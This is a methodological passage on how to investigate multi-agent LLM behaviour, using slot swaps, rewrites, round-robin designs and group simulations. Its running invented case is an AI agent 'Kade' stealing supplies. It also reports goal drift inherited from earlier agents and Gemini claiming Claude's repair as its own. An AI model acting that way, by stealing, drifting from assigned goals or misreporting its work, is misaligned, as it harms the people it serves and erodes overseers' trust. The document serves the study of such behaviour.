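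$$p\big(m,h_{A(C(x))}\big)-p\big(m,h_{C(x)}\big),$$

where the subscript shows which version of the warning the history contains. Typos that the rewriter always corrects are missing from both versions, so they can't affect the difference. Here are invented rates for the volcano chat:

| Version of Gemini's warning | Claude's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 60% |
| Calm rewrite | 35% |
| Calm rewrite made alarmed again | 45% |

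If we compared the original with the calm rewrite, we would attribute 25 points to tone. Using the double rewrite, we attribute 10 points to tone and the other 15 to whatever else the rewriter changed.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, which are programs that score text, by measuring whether starting with a vowel changed a film review's score. The effect should have been zero. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the opening to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 and stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have suggested that the vowel lowered the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect.

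The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effects simply add to the effect of the feature. The first assumption fails if calm rewrites tend to be longer than alarmed ones, which a comparison of lengths would show. A reader who doesn't know the purpose of the test should also list the facts in each version, because if the alarmed rewrite mentions fumes and the calm one doesn't, the comparison mixes tone with content.

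## Putting a different model in the same slot

An edited warning can show what makes Claude refuse, but not whether Gemini or Grok would have refused at the same point. A slot swap tests that by keeping the history and changing the model that answers it. For Kade's first theft, the investigator would put other models in Kade's place just before the theft and count how often each one steals:

1. Choose the branch point, and save the history and the state of the town.
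2. Name the comparison models in advance, and include the original model among them.
3. Give every model the same conversation, name, instructions and tools, and check the complete text that reaches each one.
4. Draw the same number of continuations from each model, alternating between models so that all of them run over the same period.
5. Score the continuations blind, and compare each newcomer with the original model.

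Claude, the original model, needs fresh runs because the recorded theft doesn't show how often that model steals. If Gemini steals in 10 percent of continuations, that means little until the investigator knows whether Claude's rate is 10 percent or 60 percent.

Gemini can't receive Claude's encrypted reasoning, so the fairest comparison leaves that reasoning out for every model, including Claude.

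The replacement model may also fail to steal because it can't use the theft tool. The investigator can check this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, to take an item with the tool. The scoring rule should count failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that a model that tries to steal and fails isn't scored as honest.

### Reading the result

Here are invented theft rates for four possible outcomes, with 100 continuations per model:

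| Outcome | Claude (original) | Grok | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them steal | 40% | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Only Claude steals | 40% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Some steal | 40% | 45% | 2% | 1% |
| Hardly any steal, even Claude | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

If all four steal, the history was enough to produce theft in any of these models, and nothing peculiar to Claude is needed to explain it. The swap doesn't show which part of the history was responsible. It also supports only a modest claim about models in general. Suppose a fraction $f$ of all models would steal there, and the investigator picks $k$ newcomers at random. All of them steal with probability $f^k$, so the 95 percent lower limit on $f$ is

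$$0.05^{1/k},$$

or 37 percent for three newcomers and 74 percent for ten. (Claude doesn't count, because its theft prompted the test.) Real models have much of their training data in common, so three of them probably say even less about the rest.

If only Claude steals, the theft depended on something about Claude. Claude may steal readily in any town, or only after a history like this one. Running all four models on a quiet history too would distinguish these explanations by filling in the missing column of the earlier two-by-two comparison.

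Mixed results may be the most common. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports an example from a simulated stock-trading task. Recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under adversarial pressure, but they often drifted from it when they continued the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. The size of the effect varied widely between model families, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. An accurate description of such a result has to name both the models and the kind of history, because the behavior depends on both.

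In the last row, either the original theft was a rare event or the reconstruction is incomplete, and the newcomers' rates can't show which.

### Nine models on one another's histories

A swap at one branch point supports a conclusion about that moment only. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, covered many conversations. One model wrote every assistant turn except the last, and then a second model wrote the last one. With nine models in each position there were 81 combinations, including nine in which one model wrote everything. Each combination ran on 200 conversations from each of two tests:

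- CoQA asks ten questions about a passage. The score measures how well the words of the tenth answer match the correct answer.
- Multi-IF has three turns, each of which adds requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A conversation succeeds only if it meets all the requirements.

If $s_{A\to B}(e)$ is the score on conversation $e$ when model $A$ writes the earlier turns and model $B$ the last one, the effect of the switch is

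$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mathbb{E}_e\,[\,s_{A\to B}(e)-s_{B\to B}(e)\,].$$

The comparison is paired, so differences in difficulty between conversations cancel out. To get intervals, Khraishi and colleagues resampled whole conversations.

On Multi-IF, the effects ranged from a loss of 7.6 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 finished conversations that GPT-5-nano had begun, to a gain of 13.1, when GPT-5-nano finished conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun. On CoQA, they ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 4.2. Of the 144 switches in the two tests, 34 had effects that were significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about seven expected by chance.

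These effects compare two histories for one model. A slot swap compares two models on one history, and the paper's raw scores allow that comparison as well. Here are the Multi-IF success rates for two of the models:

| Earlier turns by | Last turn by GPT-5-nano | Last turn by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 33.3% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9% | 42.9% |

When each model wrote its whole conversation, Haiku's success rate was 9.6 points higher. When both models continued the same history, their rates differed by 2.1 points or not at all. Most or all of the gap between the complete runs therefore came from the earlier turns rather than the last message. Part of this result may be due to how success is scored, because the score also reflects how well the earlier turns met their own requirements.

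On CoQA, which scores only the last answer, the model that wrote that answer mattered more than the model that wrote the history. Haiku scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5-nano when each wrote every answer, 4.8 points higher when both continued from GPT-5-nano's histories, and 2.3 points higher when both continued from Haiku's. The passage stayed in the history, so every model had the evidence it needed to answer correctly. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the last model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled instead of going back to the passage.

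### Working one cell by hand

Khraishi and colleagues then asked how much of the table two numbers per model could explain. They fitted

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mu+\alpha_A+\beta_B+\varepsilon_{A,B}$$

to the 72 combinations with a switch. Here $\mu$ is the average effect of a switch. The prefix influence $\alpha_A$ measures how much better or worse than average other models do on histories by $A$. The suffix susceptibility $\beta_B$ measures how much better or worse than average $B$ does on histories by others, compared with its own. The residual $\varepsilon_{A,B}$ is whatever remains for that particular pair. When the researchers predicted each combination from all the others, the model explained 70 percent of the variance on CoQA and 74 percent on Multi-IF.

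Take the largest loss, GPT-5-nano followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 on Multi-IF. Fitting the model to the published table gives these values, in percentage points:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Average effect of a switch, $\mu$ | +2.0 |
| Prefix influence of GPT-5-nano, $\alpha$ | −2.6 |
| Suffix susceptibility of Haiku, $\beta$ | −4.0 |
| Predicted effect | −4.6 |
| Observed effect | −7.6 |
| Residual, $\varepsilon$ | −3.0 |

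GPT-5-nano's prefix influence is −2.6 after adjusting for a gap in its row. Subtracting the overall average from its row average would give −3.5, but GPT-5-nano gained more than any other model when given another model's history, and its own row can't include that gain.

GPT-5-nano's histories are thus less helpful than most, and Haiku benefits less than most from other models' histories. Together with the average effect, these two tendencies predict 4.6 of the 7.6 points lost. The remaining 3.0 points could easily be noise rather than an effect specific to this pair of models. The 95 percent interval for this cell excludes zero but the 99 percent interval doesn't, which implies a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points. The largest residual in the Multi-IF table is only 4.4 points.

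The unexplained part could therefore come from real interactions between particular models or from sampling error, and one run of the table can't separate the two. Repeating the switch on new conversations would separate them, because only a real interaction should reappear. Until that is done, an investigator can't yet claim that Haiku reacts badly to GPT-5-nano in particular. The averages also can't replace a swap in a case like Kade's, because they leave over a quarter of the variation between pairs unpredicted and don't cover variation from one conversation to the next at all.

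The explained part also needs caution, because all eight effects for a given last writer subtract the same no-switch run. If that run scored low by chance, all eight would look like gains, and the bad luck would appear in the fit as susceptibility. Predicting one cell from the others doesn't expose this error, because the others contain it too. Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5-nano's average gain of 10 points on Multi-IF, but it could explain some of the smaller values. A second no-switch run for each model would help show whether it does, with little extra compute.

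A model's susceptibility on one task may also not predict its susceptibility on another well. Across the two tests, prefix influence correlated at about 0.6 and suffix susceptibility at only 0.2. But with nine models, the rough 95 percent intervals are −0.1 to 0.9 for prefix influence and −0.5 to 0.8 for suffix susceptibility, so it isn't clear that either is more stable than the other.

### Habits that pass to the newcomer

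A new model that steals when put in Kade's slot may be reacting to the situation or continuing Kade's behavior. Tian found that replacement models pick up their predecessor's writing style, and Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that they also pick up working habits.

In one task, an agent had to buy six compatible products within a shared budget, one product per session. One model handled roughly the first quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions. A second model handled the rest, with the full record of the earlier sessions in its history, including the first model's reasoning. In the comparison runs, a single model handled every session.

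Choi and colleagues measured habits such as the length of search queries or the share of reasoning steps that mentioned the budget. Let $v_X$ and $v_Y$ be the average values for models $X$ and $Y$ on their own histories, and $v_{X\to Y}$ the value for $Y$ on a history by $X$. The normalized shift is

$$\pi_{X\to Y}=\frac{v_{X\to Y}-v_Y}{v_X-v_Y}.$$

A shift of 0 means $Y$ kept its own habit, and 1 means it fully adopted $X$'s. A negative value means $Y$ moved away from $X$, and a value above 1 means it went past $X$.

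For example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B wrote 3.82 words per shopping query on its own history, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B wrote 8.18. After inheriting the larger model's history, the small one wrote about 7.92:

$$\pi=\frac{7.92-3.82}{8.18-3.82}=0.94.$$

The shift in the opposite direction was 0.85, so the larger model's queries shrank to about 4.5 words. Each model's queries were now close to the other's usual length, so anyone who identified the models by query length would have mistaken each for the other.

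The formula becomes unstable when the two models already behave alike, because the denominator is then close to zero. Choi and colleagues left out habits on which the two baselines differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The raw values are still worth checking, because the formula can score an increase in both models as extreme imitation by one and extreme resistance by the other. In a web-search task with summarized histories, both models searched more than either did on its own history, and the shifts in the number of searches were 4.04 in one direction of the swap and −3.93 in the other. The summaries must have changed the models' behavior in a way that had nothing to do with imitation.

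Another model's history affected success rates as well as habits. Models usually did better when continuing from a stronger model's history and worse when continuing from a weaker one's. Across models and tasks, the change in the swapped-in model's success rate correlated at 0.93 with the gap between the two models' success rates on their own histories.

An alternative explanation is that stronger models leave better results behind, since a correct first purchase makes the next one easier. To test this, Choi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs in which the inherited and self-written histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The correlation was still 0.91, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. The changes became smaller, so earlier correctness probably explains part of them. Matching on success also doesn't control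 for what the agent bought, which can differ between two failed sessions.

Replacing each earlier session with a summary weakened the transfer. The small model's shift in query length went from 0.94 to −0.17, and the large model's from 0.85 to 0.46. The summaries also left out material that was useful to the small model. Its average success rate across three tasks after taking over from the large model was 28.6 percent with the full record and 14.7 percent with summaries. The experiments used one run per setting and only models whose reasoning is readable, so they don't show how strongly Claude, GPT or Gemini would take on a predecessor's habits.

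If all the replacement models steal, they may be imitating Kade's earlier turns, which are still in the history. The later the branch point, the more of those turns they see, and the more alike the models may look.

The timing of the swap also matters, because the decision may already have been made. In the earlier table of invented rates, the theft rate had reached 88 percent once Kade wrote a plan to take supplies. A model swapped in after the plan would largely carry out Claude's decision, while one swapped in before it would have to make its own. Ganz and colleagues found a similar contrast in how much a stronger Claude model could improve on a weaker one's start. The stronger model recovered 86 percent of the quality gap when the user revealed the requirements gradually and neither model could finish before the last one arrived, compared with 47 percent in software repair.

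### Turns that the newcomer did not write

In the usual chat format, the replacement model receives Kade's earlier messages in the assistant role, as though it had written them. Claude wrote those messages, so when Gemini replaces it, Gemini continues Claude's text as if it were its own. A difference between the two models' continuations might come from this mismatch rather than from their tendencies.

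Models do process their own text differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads it out:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v.$$

Asvin G. and Lindsey gave five chat models one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Overall, they report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was widest when the text was in the assistant role. The version of that model without chat training had no such gap.

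A change of that size could matter for rare behaviors. If a model chooses between two replies with probabilities of 98 and 2 percent, the entropy is 0.10. At 90 and 10 percent, the entropy is 0.33, a little over three times as high, and the rarer reply is five times as likely. A swapped-in model could therefore show unusual behavior more often than the original model only because the history isn't its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy over tokens, not the rate of any behavior, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

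A model that is swapped in may also notice that it didn't write the earlier turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text in the assistant role that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and recorded whether its final answer reverted to its usual preference and whether it said, when asked afterward, that some of its earlier text had been inserted.

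On untouched conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm. On altered ones, it gave these results:

| Inserted text | Noticed | Reverted without noticing | Noticed but went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of its reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of its answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| A whole earlier turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Opus reverted in 48.6 percent of cases overall when the inserted text was the start of its reasoning. In 32 to 40 percent of trials it did one of the two things without the other, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

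Noticing and reverting also have different causes. When another model had reworded the inserted text, Opus's odds of noticing rose 4.7-fold, but the rewording had little effect on whether it reverted. When the text argued against Opus's preference instead of for it, the odds of reverting rose 32-fold and the odds of noticing only 1.7-fold.

The last row of the table is closest to a slot swap, but Opus would probably notice more than 9 percent of swapped turns, because another model would have written them. In these trials, Opus wrote the inserted text itself, on instruction. If the 4.7-fold increase applies equally to whole turns, Opus would notice about 30 percent of swapped turns.

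If Gemini receives a plan to steal as its own and reverts to honest behavior, that may be exactly the tendency the swap should reveal. The swap is misleading when the new model behaves differently because it recognizes that the history isn't its own. Open signs of such recognition seem to be rare. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models simply to continue a conversation with one replaced turn, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1 percent of its replies.

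Recognition may be more common when the history contains serious misconduct. When asked about transcripts in which an AI agent had, for example, sabotaged research, Opus said in 88 percent of cases that the earlier messages weren't its own. But Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of Opus behaving that way, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing such messages. Opus may have been rejecting the conduct rather than recognizing that another model wrote the messages.

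Formatting can also expose inserted turns. When Wang and colleagues reloaded saved conversations, their testing software added a tag with an encoded ID number to GPT-5.2's messages. The transcript viewer didn't display the tags, but the tested model received them, and Opus sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. On chat logs, removing the tags changed Opus's attribution rate by 24 percentage points. An investigator who read only the visible transcript would have concluded that Opus had recognized another model's writing.

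### Separating the model from the mismatch

The simplest remedy is to present Kade's earlier turns as another participant's. They go in the user role under Kade's name, and the new model joins under a different name with the same tools and instructions. Claude has to receive the history in this form too, or both the format and the model will change. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama's entropy was still lowest on its own text when that text was in the user role, so this format reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. It also changes the question slightly, from what a model would do as Kade to what it would do after watching Kade. If the theft rates are the same in both formats, presenting Kade's turns as the new model's own probably didn't matter.

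Warning the replacement model that some of its turns may have been inserted is a worse idea. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, such a warning raised Opus's rate of reverting by 17 to 45 points. It also raised the rate at which Opus abandoned its position in untouched conversations with an earlier turn, from 1 to 12 percent. A plain statement of fact, like the notice in Ganz and colleagues' handoffs that a previous agent had worked on the task, is less likely to have these effects.

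The investigator can also measure recognition by asking the model, in a copy of the conversation after each continuation has ended, whether it wrote the earlier turns. Asking the same question about histories the model did write gives the false-alarm rate. Results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Opus was barely better than chance with the standard question when whole inserted turns argued against its preference. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and untouched conversations) rose to about 70 percent when it could reason first or had a description of the signs to look for. Answers can also reflect things other than recognition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own work.

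If the swapped-in model recognizes the history as foreign in a share $r$ of its continuations, and the rest go as they would have gone anyway, recognition can change its theft rate by at most $r$. Suppose Claude steals in 40 percent of continuations and Gemini in 10 percent. Recognition in 9 percent of Gemini's continuations can't account for the 30-point gap, but recognition in 60 percent could. The safest value for $r$ is the highest rate that any wording of the question produces. This limit doesn't cover effects like the change in entropy, which may occur without any recognition the model can report.

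Measuring those effects requires a comparison with runs in which the new model wrote the history itself, as in Khraishi and colleagues' no-switch runs. If Gemini steals in 10 percent of continuations from Kade's slot and 10 percent after a similar history of its own, the mismatch had little net effect. If it steals in 35 percent after its own history, the low rate in Kade's slot reflects the turns another model wrote more than it reflects Gemini.

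A similar history may be hard to get, since Gemini might never have gone near the storeroom. The investigator can run Gemini many times with the other participants' messages fixed and keep the runs that reach a comparable point, much as Choi and colleagues matched histories by the successes and failures they contained. But those runs may be unusual for Gemini.

Alternatively, Gemini can rewrite Kade's turns in its own words, keeping the facts unchanged. The rewriting instructions should include samples of Gemini's ordinary messages. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus five of its own answers to imitate while writing the inserted text, Opus later noticed the text in 6 percent of cases when the text was the start of its reasoning, and in none when the text was the start of an answer or a whole turn. Claude should also rewrite Kade's turns and continue from its own version, so that rewriting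 affects both sides of the comparison.

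## Changing a participant from the first turn

A slot swap compares models on a history that already exists, so it can't show whether that history would have come about with a different model in the slot. Suppose Claude and Gemini both steal in 40 percent of continuations from the moment before Kade's first theft. The swap finds no difference between them. But suppose also that Claude, playing Kade from the first day, ends up beside an unguarded storeroom in 50 percent of runs, and Gemini in only 5 percent. If the 40 percent rate holds each time, then

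$$P(\text{theft})=P(\text{reaches the storeroom})\times P(\text{theft}\mid\text{reaches the storeroom})$$

comes to 20 percent for Claude and 2 percent for Gemini.

To measure the first factor, the investigator changes the model in one slot before the first turn and has every participant write all of its turns again. The difference in results between the two line-ups is a total effect, so it includes the model's influence on what the other participants did.

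### Choosing the line-ups

For a case like Kade's, the natural choice is to replace one participant and keep the rest of the group. Self-play shows where a model's conversations go when no other model takes part, and running all pairs shows which behaviors depend on the partner. Seven models make a manageable 21 pairs, but four models can fill the ten slots of a simulated town in more than a million ways ($4^{10}$), which is too many to test.

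Every line-up of models should start under the same conditions. *The Geometry of Dialogue* (2025) describes a simple procedure for pairs, in which all models receive the same instructions, the first message is fixed and the first speaker is chosen at random. It generates only one conversation per pair, but it would be better to generate several, with each model speaking first in half of them. If the participants have different roles, such as supporter and opponent, each pair also needs to be run with the roles swapped.

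### Where a model's conversations with itself end up

The best-known self-play result comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that the conversations tend to settle into from many starting points. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with hardly any words. Because both participants were Opus 4, the result doesn't show whether Opus 4 would lead another model to the same state or whether the other model would lead it somewhere else.

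Ko and Geiping studied both self-play and mixed pairs. Seven models debated 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. One participant received reasons to support a statement and the other reasons to oppose it. In self-play, Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, copies of GPT-4o mini praised each other, and copies of Nvidia's Nemotron repeated slogans.

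To compare endings, Ko and Geiping turned each final message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and subtracted the average for the topic. They conclude that each model's endings occupy a separate region, because a separation score exceeded 1 for every model. But the score can't be 1 or less. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of model $A$'s own endings, which works out to

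$$1+\frac{W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A},$$

where $\mu$ is a model's average ending and $W$ the spread around it. Two models with identical endings would score 2, and the reported scores run from 1.5 to 4.1.

A test that shuffled the model labels is more informative. It showed that endings clustered by model more than expected by chance, but the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.07 in a two-dimensional projection, so the models' end regions overlap a good deal.

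Two controls address other explanations. When both participants had a neutral "discussant" role, the models still drifted toward different regions, so the assigned sides didn't create the pattern. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the runs ended in similar regions. Both controls rely on comparing plotted paths by eye.

### How far each model moves toward its partner

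In the mixed debates, Ko and Geiping measured each model's movement against its own self-play. Let $s_A$ be the embedding of $A$'s final message in self-play on a topic, and $m_{A|B}$ the embedding of its final message on the same topic against $B$. The partnerward pull on $A$ is

$$\alpha_{A|B}=\frac{(m_{A|B}-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}.$$

It is 0 if $A$ moved no closer to $B$'s usual ending along the line between them, and 1 if it went the whole way. Dominance compares the two pulls, and contraction measures how much closer together the models ended:

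$$\Delta_{A\succ B}=\alpha_{B|A}-\alpha_{A|B},\qquad C_{AB}=1-\frac{\lVert m_{A|B}-m_{B|A}\rVert}{\lVert s_A-s_B\rVert}.$$

Suppose that, on a plane, $A$'s self-play ends at (0, 0) and $B$'s at (10, 0). In their debate, $A$ ends at (3, 4) and $B$ at (4, 4). The pull on $A$ is 0.3 and on $B$ 0.6, so $A$ dominates by 0.3. The distance between them shrank from 10 to 1, a contraction of 90 percent. Both also moved 4 units sideways, which the pull does not measure.

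| Model | Average pull toward its partners |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 |

Contraction averaged 23.6 percent. It ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini.

Claude Haiku moved least, while its partners moved 0.63 of the way toward it on average. It dominated Nemotron by 0.54 and GPT-4o mini by 0.51. Its lead over Qwen was 0.04, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.18, although Ko and Geiping describe it as dominating all its partners. The share of its partners' arguments that commented on the conversation was 15 percentage points higher with Haiku than in self-play, and no other model raised that share by as much as 4 points. In a debate about banning cell phones, for example, Haiku generated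 a question about whether the two had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it, and Gemini Flash Lite's reply continued the theme.

The pull has a bias that anyone who copies the method should know about. Suppose $B$ has no influence on $A$, and $m_{A|B}$ is just another random ending of the kind $A$ reaches alone. The recorded $s_A$ lies some distance from $A$'s average by luck, and that luck also affects the line from which the pull is measured. The expected pull is then not zero but roughly

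$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{d^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two models' average endings on the topic and $\sigma^2$ is the variance from run to run. If all three terms in the denominator are equal, a model that ignores its partner will show a pull of about a third. A second self-play run, put in place of the mixed debate, would measure this baseline.

Ko and Geiping did use a baseline for sideways movement. Models moved sideways by 0.82 of the distance between the self-play endings, but a model's ordinary variation between topics would alone give 0.75. A pull of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a model was "halfway persuaded". Noise raises the pull, so it is less likely to explain Haiku's low figure.

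Noise doesn't inflate contraction in the same way, but overlap in content could. Two models in one debate are discussing the same points by the end, and that alone could make their last messages more alike than messages from two separate debates.

GPT-4.1 nano's high pull is the least certain result in the table. Nano debated only GPT-4o mini, so we can't tell whether nano is easy to move, GPT-4o mini moves every model, or the two affect each other in an unusual way.

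### Actor, partner and relationship effects

Social psychologists have the same difficulty with people. If Ruth smiles a lot at Omar, she may smile at everyone, everyone may smile at Omar, or there may be something between the two of them. The psychologist David Kenny's social relations model separates these with a round robin, in which every member of a group meets every other. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, describes it as a two-way model with an interaction. If $X_{ij}$ is how much $i$ shows a behavior toward $j$, then

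$$X_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+g_{ij}+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The actor effect $a_i$ is how much $i$ shows the behavior across all partners, and the partner effect $b_j$ is how much $j$ draws it out of everyone. The relationship effect $g_{ij}$ is what remains for that pair, and $e_{ij}$ is error. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites this model as a reason to treat an agent's messages as depending on both its partner and its own role.

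In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model reply to a forum post and a second model then reply to both the post and the first reply. The four models they used came from the same Llama base model and differed in their later training. Instruct is Meta's own chat version, the two Tülu models follow an open training recipe, and R1-Distill learned to reason from the outputs of a DeepSeek model. The table gives the percentage of second replies that hedged. Brackets mark the cases where a model was paired with itself.

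| Second model | After Instruct | After Tülu DPO | After Tülu RLVR | After R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | (40) | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| Tülu DPO | 28 | (21) | 24 | 20 |
| Tülu RLVR | 29 | 21 | (23) | 22 |
| R1-Distill | 20 | 16 | 16 | (34) |

People can't meet themselves, so the usual analysis leaves the self-pairings out. Plain row averages are then unfair, because each model has faced a different set of partners. Malloy (2022), in *ARRMA*, gives the corrected formula for $n$ participants:

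$$a_i=\frac{(n-1)^2}{n(n-2)}M_{i\cdot}+\frac{n-1}{n(n-2)}M_{\cdot i}-\frac{n-1}{n-2}M.$$

$M_{i\cdot}$ is the average of $i$'s row, $M_{\cdot i}$ is the average of its column, and $M$ is the average of all the cells, excluding self-pairings. The partner effect uses the same formula with the row and column averages swapped.

R1-Distill hedged in 17.3 percent of its replies to the other three models, and they hedged in 27.3 percent of their replies to it. The overall average is 25.4 percent. With $n=4$, its actor effect is

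$$\tfrac98(17.3)+\tfrac38(27.3)-\tfrac32(25.4)=-8.4.$$

The next table shows the results of the same calculation for every model. The prediction for each self-pairing is the overall average plus the model's own two effects.

| Model | Actor effect | Partner effect | Predicted with itself | Observed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | +12.4 | +4.4 | 42% | 40% |
| Tülu DPO | −2.3 | −2.5 | 21% | 21% |
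| Tülu RLVR | −1.8 | −1.0 | 23% | 23% |
| R1-Distill | −8.4 | −0.9 | 16% | 34% |

Between different models, no relationship effect is larger than about 3 points. For three of the four models, behavior with other models predicts behavior with a copy of itself to within about 2 points. But R1-Distill hedges twice as often with a copy of itself as its behavior with other models predicts.

The rest of the table suggests that the exchange between two copies is unusual, so R1-Distill's 34 percent there may not be its natural rate of hedging. Treating it as the natural rate would lead to the conclusion that the other models suppress R1-Distill's hedging. Ko and Geiping's measures all use self-play as the baseline, so some of the change they attribute to a partner may come from the absence of a copy that was reinforcing the model's habits.

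The hedging result comes from exchanges of only two replies, and a reply counted as hedging if its last paragraph contained one of 18 phrases, such as "perhaps" or "I think". For these models, that count agreed only fairly well with an AI judge. A similar R1-Distill model built on Qwen hedged in 19 to 20 percent of replies regardless of which model it answered, though the count was even less reliable for that model. Still, R1-Distill's rate varied by 18 percentage points among partners built on one base model, more than any hedging gap Zhang and colleagues found between comparable models from different families. Replacing one Llama version with another can therefore be a substantial change.

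### What changes when the participants are models

Self-play fills the empty diagonal, which allows the check in the last table. The other advantage is that two models can repeat their first meeting as often as the investigator likes, which two people can't do. Relationship effects, like switch effects, can't be told from error without repeated measurements, as Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) point out in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*. In the hedging table, each cell has about 100,000 exchanges, so sampling error is far below a point.

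Generalizing is harder with models than with people. Kenny treats the participants as a sample from a population and asks how much people vary. An investigator studying models usually picks a few, several of which share training, and wants to know about each one. The actor effects above describe these four Llama versions relative to each other, and would change if a fifth were added.

The score should also measure one participant, because a score for the pair can suggest an influence that isn't there. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds about the causes of climate change. A discussant with no assigned view debated an opponent that argued for human causes, for natural causes or for neither. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite took both roles. Each rated its own position from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes) before and after the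 debate.

| Discussant and opponent | Change in the gap | Discussant's shift | Opponent's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna and Luna | −1.26 | −0.11 | +1.23 |
| Gemini and Gemini | −0.25 | −0.63 | +0.07 |
| Luna and Gemini | +0.83 | +0.03 | −0.79 |
| Gemini and Luna | +0.70 | −0.93 | +1.16 |

The gap narrowed between copies and widened between different models. The individual shifts suggest that much of this pattern would appear even if neither model responded to the other. Luna as opponent moved about 1.2 points toward human causes whichever model it faced, and Luna as discussant started near the top of the scale and stayed there. Two Lunas end up close together because both end up at the view Luna tends toward. Gemini as opponent is the main exception, since it held its position against a copy and moved away from Luna's position.

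### Groups larger than two

Results from pairs of agents may still be a poor guide to how a group behaves. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly drawn agents each choose one of two words. They each gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. Most groups eventually settle on one word. The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words, filling each group with copies of a single model.

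Interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways. It often amplified them, so that a mild lean in one agent became a near-certain outcome for the group. It also created preferences that no agent had at the start. GPT-4o began with no preference between "White" and "African", but its groups tended to settle on "African", and did so more often as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Groups settling on "African" |
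|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In other cases, interaction reversed the preference. Llama 3.1 initially favored "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". A test of one or two copies would have predicted the wrong word.

Flint and colleagues explain that group size matters because it changes how much early luck affects the outcome. In a small group, whichever word gets ahead early by chance fills most agents' memories and wins, while in a large group early luck averages out and the outcome depends on how the model responds to mixed memories. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

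The group's behavior did follow from the individual model's behavior across all its possible memories. An agent can have $1+4+4^2+4^3+4^4+4^5=1{,}365$ different memories in this game. Flint and colleagues recorded the model's word probabilities after each one and used them to simulate the groups. The simulations agreed closely with live runs. The solo test failed because it covered only the empty memory. A group chat has far too many possible histories to test each one, so the only practical way to learn what a group does is to run it at its real size.

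The study doesn't cover groups that mix models. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, bias again appeared and grew with group size, but reversals in that setting need further testing.

### The price of starting over

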